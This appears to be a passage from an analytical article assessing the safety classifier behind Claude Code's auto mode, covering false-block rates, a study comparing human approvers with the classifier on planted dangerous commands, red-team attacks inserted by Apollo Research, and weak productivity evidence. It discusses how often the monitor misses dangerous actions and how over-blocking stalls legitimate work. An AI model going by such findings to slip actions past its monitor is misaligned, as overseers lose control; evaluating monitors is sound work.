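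Neither Anthropic's March account nor its August article reports how many tasks the agent abandoned after a false block, how many it finished by a worse route, or how much longer the tasks took. The 0.4% rate measures only mistaken verdicts. Engineers could measure their consequences by running the same tasks with and without the classifier on disposable copies of a project, then comparing which tasks the agent completed, how well it did them, and how long they took.

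The share of sessions with a denial doesn't distinguish correct blocks from false ones. At one customer, the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one denial. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents this as evidence that auto mode was "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But if every denial had been a mistake, an error rate of 0.4% per action would produce the same 10% in sessions with about 26 checked actions each.

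### Compared with people who approve each action

Anthropic's case for making auto mode the default rests mainly on a comparison with human approval. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with an agent. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. (It changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous could run.)

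The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. People also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more approval requests.

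The gap is too large to be due to chance, though the setting probably widened it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and they might have been more careful with their own projects. The commands were also meant to be clearly dangerous, so the 89% may not apply to less obvious cases. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode protects against hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

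The study has a larger gap on false prunes, because Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands each reviewer stopped but not how many harmless ones. The testers' low score may partly reflect a habit of approving requests, which is usually right because most requests concern routine commands. In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of these requests.

Users object much more often when the agent shows them a whole plan, and they reject 39% of plans. They may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But reviewing one plan takes less attention than reviewing a hundred separate steps, and it lets the user ask for a better approach before the agent has changed anything.

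Another result suggests that a filter can improve without becoming stricter. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic's engineers responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This kind of information could also help the classifier allow harmless actions, since a deletion matters less when there is no unsaved work to lose. But Anthropic doesn't report how the change affected the rate of false blocks.

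Anthropic reports that business customers who used auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than those who did not. This comparison is the closest thing to a measurement of useful work, but it is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose whether to use it. Developers who already relied heavily on agents had the most to gain from fewer interruptions, and they may have submitted more pull requests anyway. The count also doesn't measure the size or quality of the changes.

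Even a randomised trial with the same result would not show how much harm false blocks do. People in manual mode have to answer a request for almost every command, so auto mode could block many acceptable actions and still save them time. Measuring the harm requires comparing auto mode with an agent that has no filter, or with one whose filter makes fewer mistakes.
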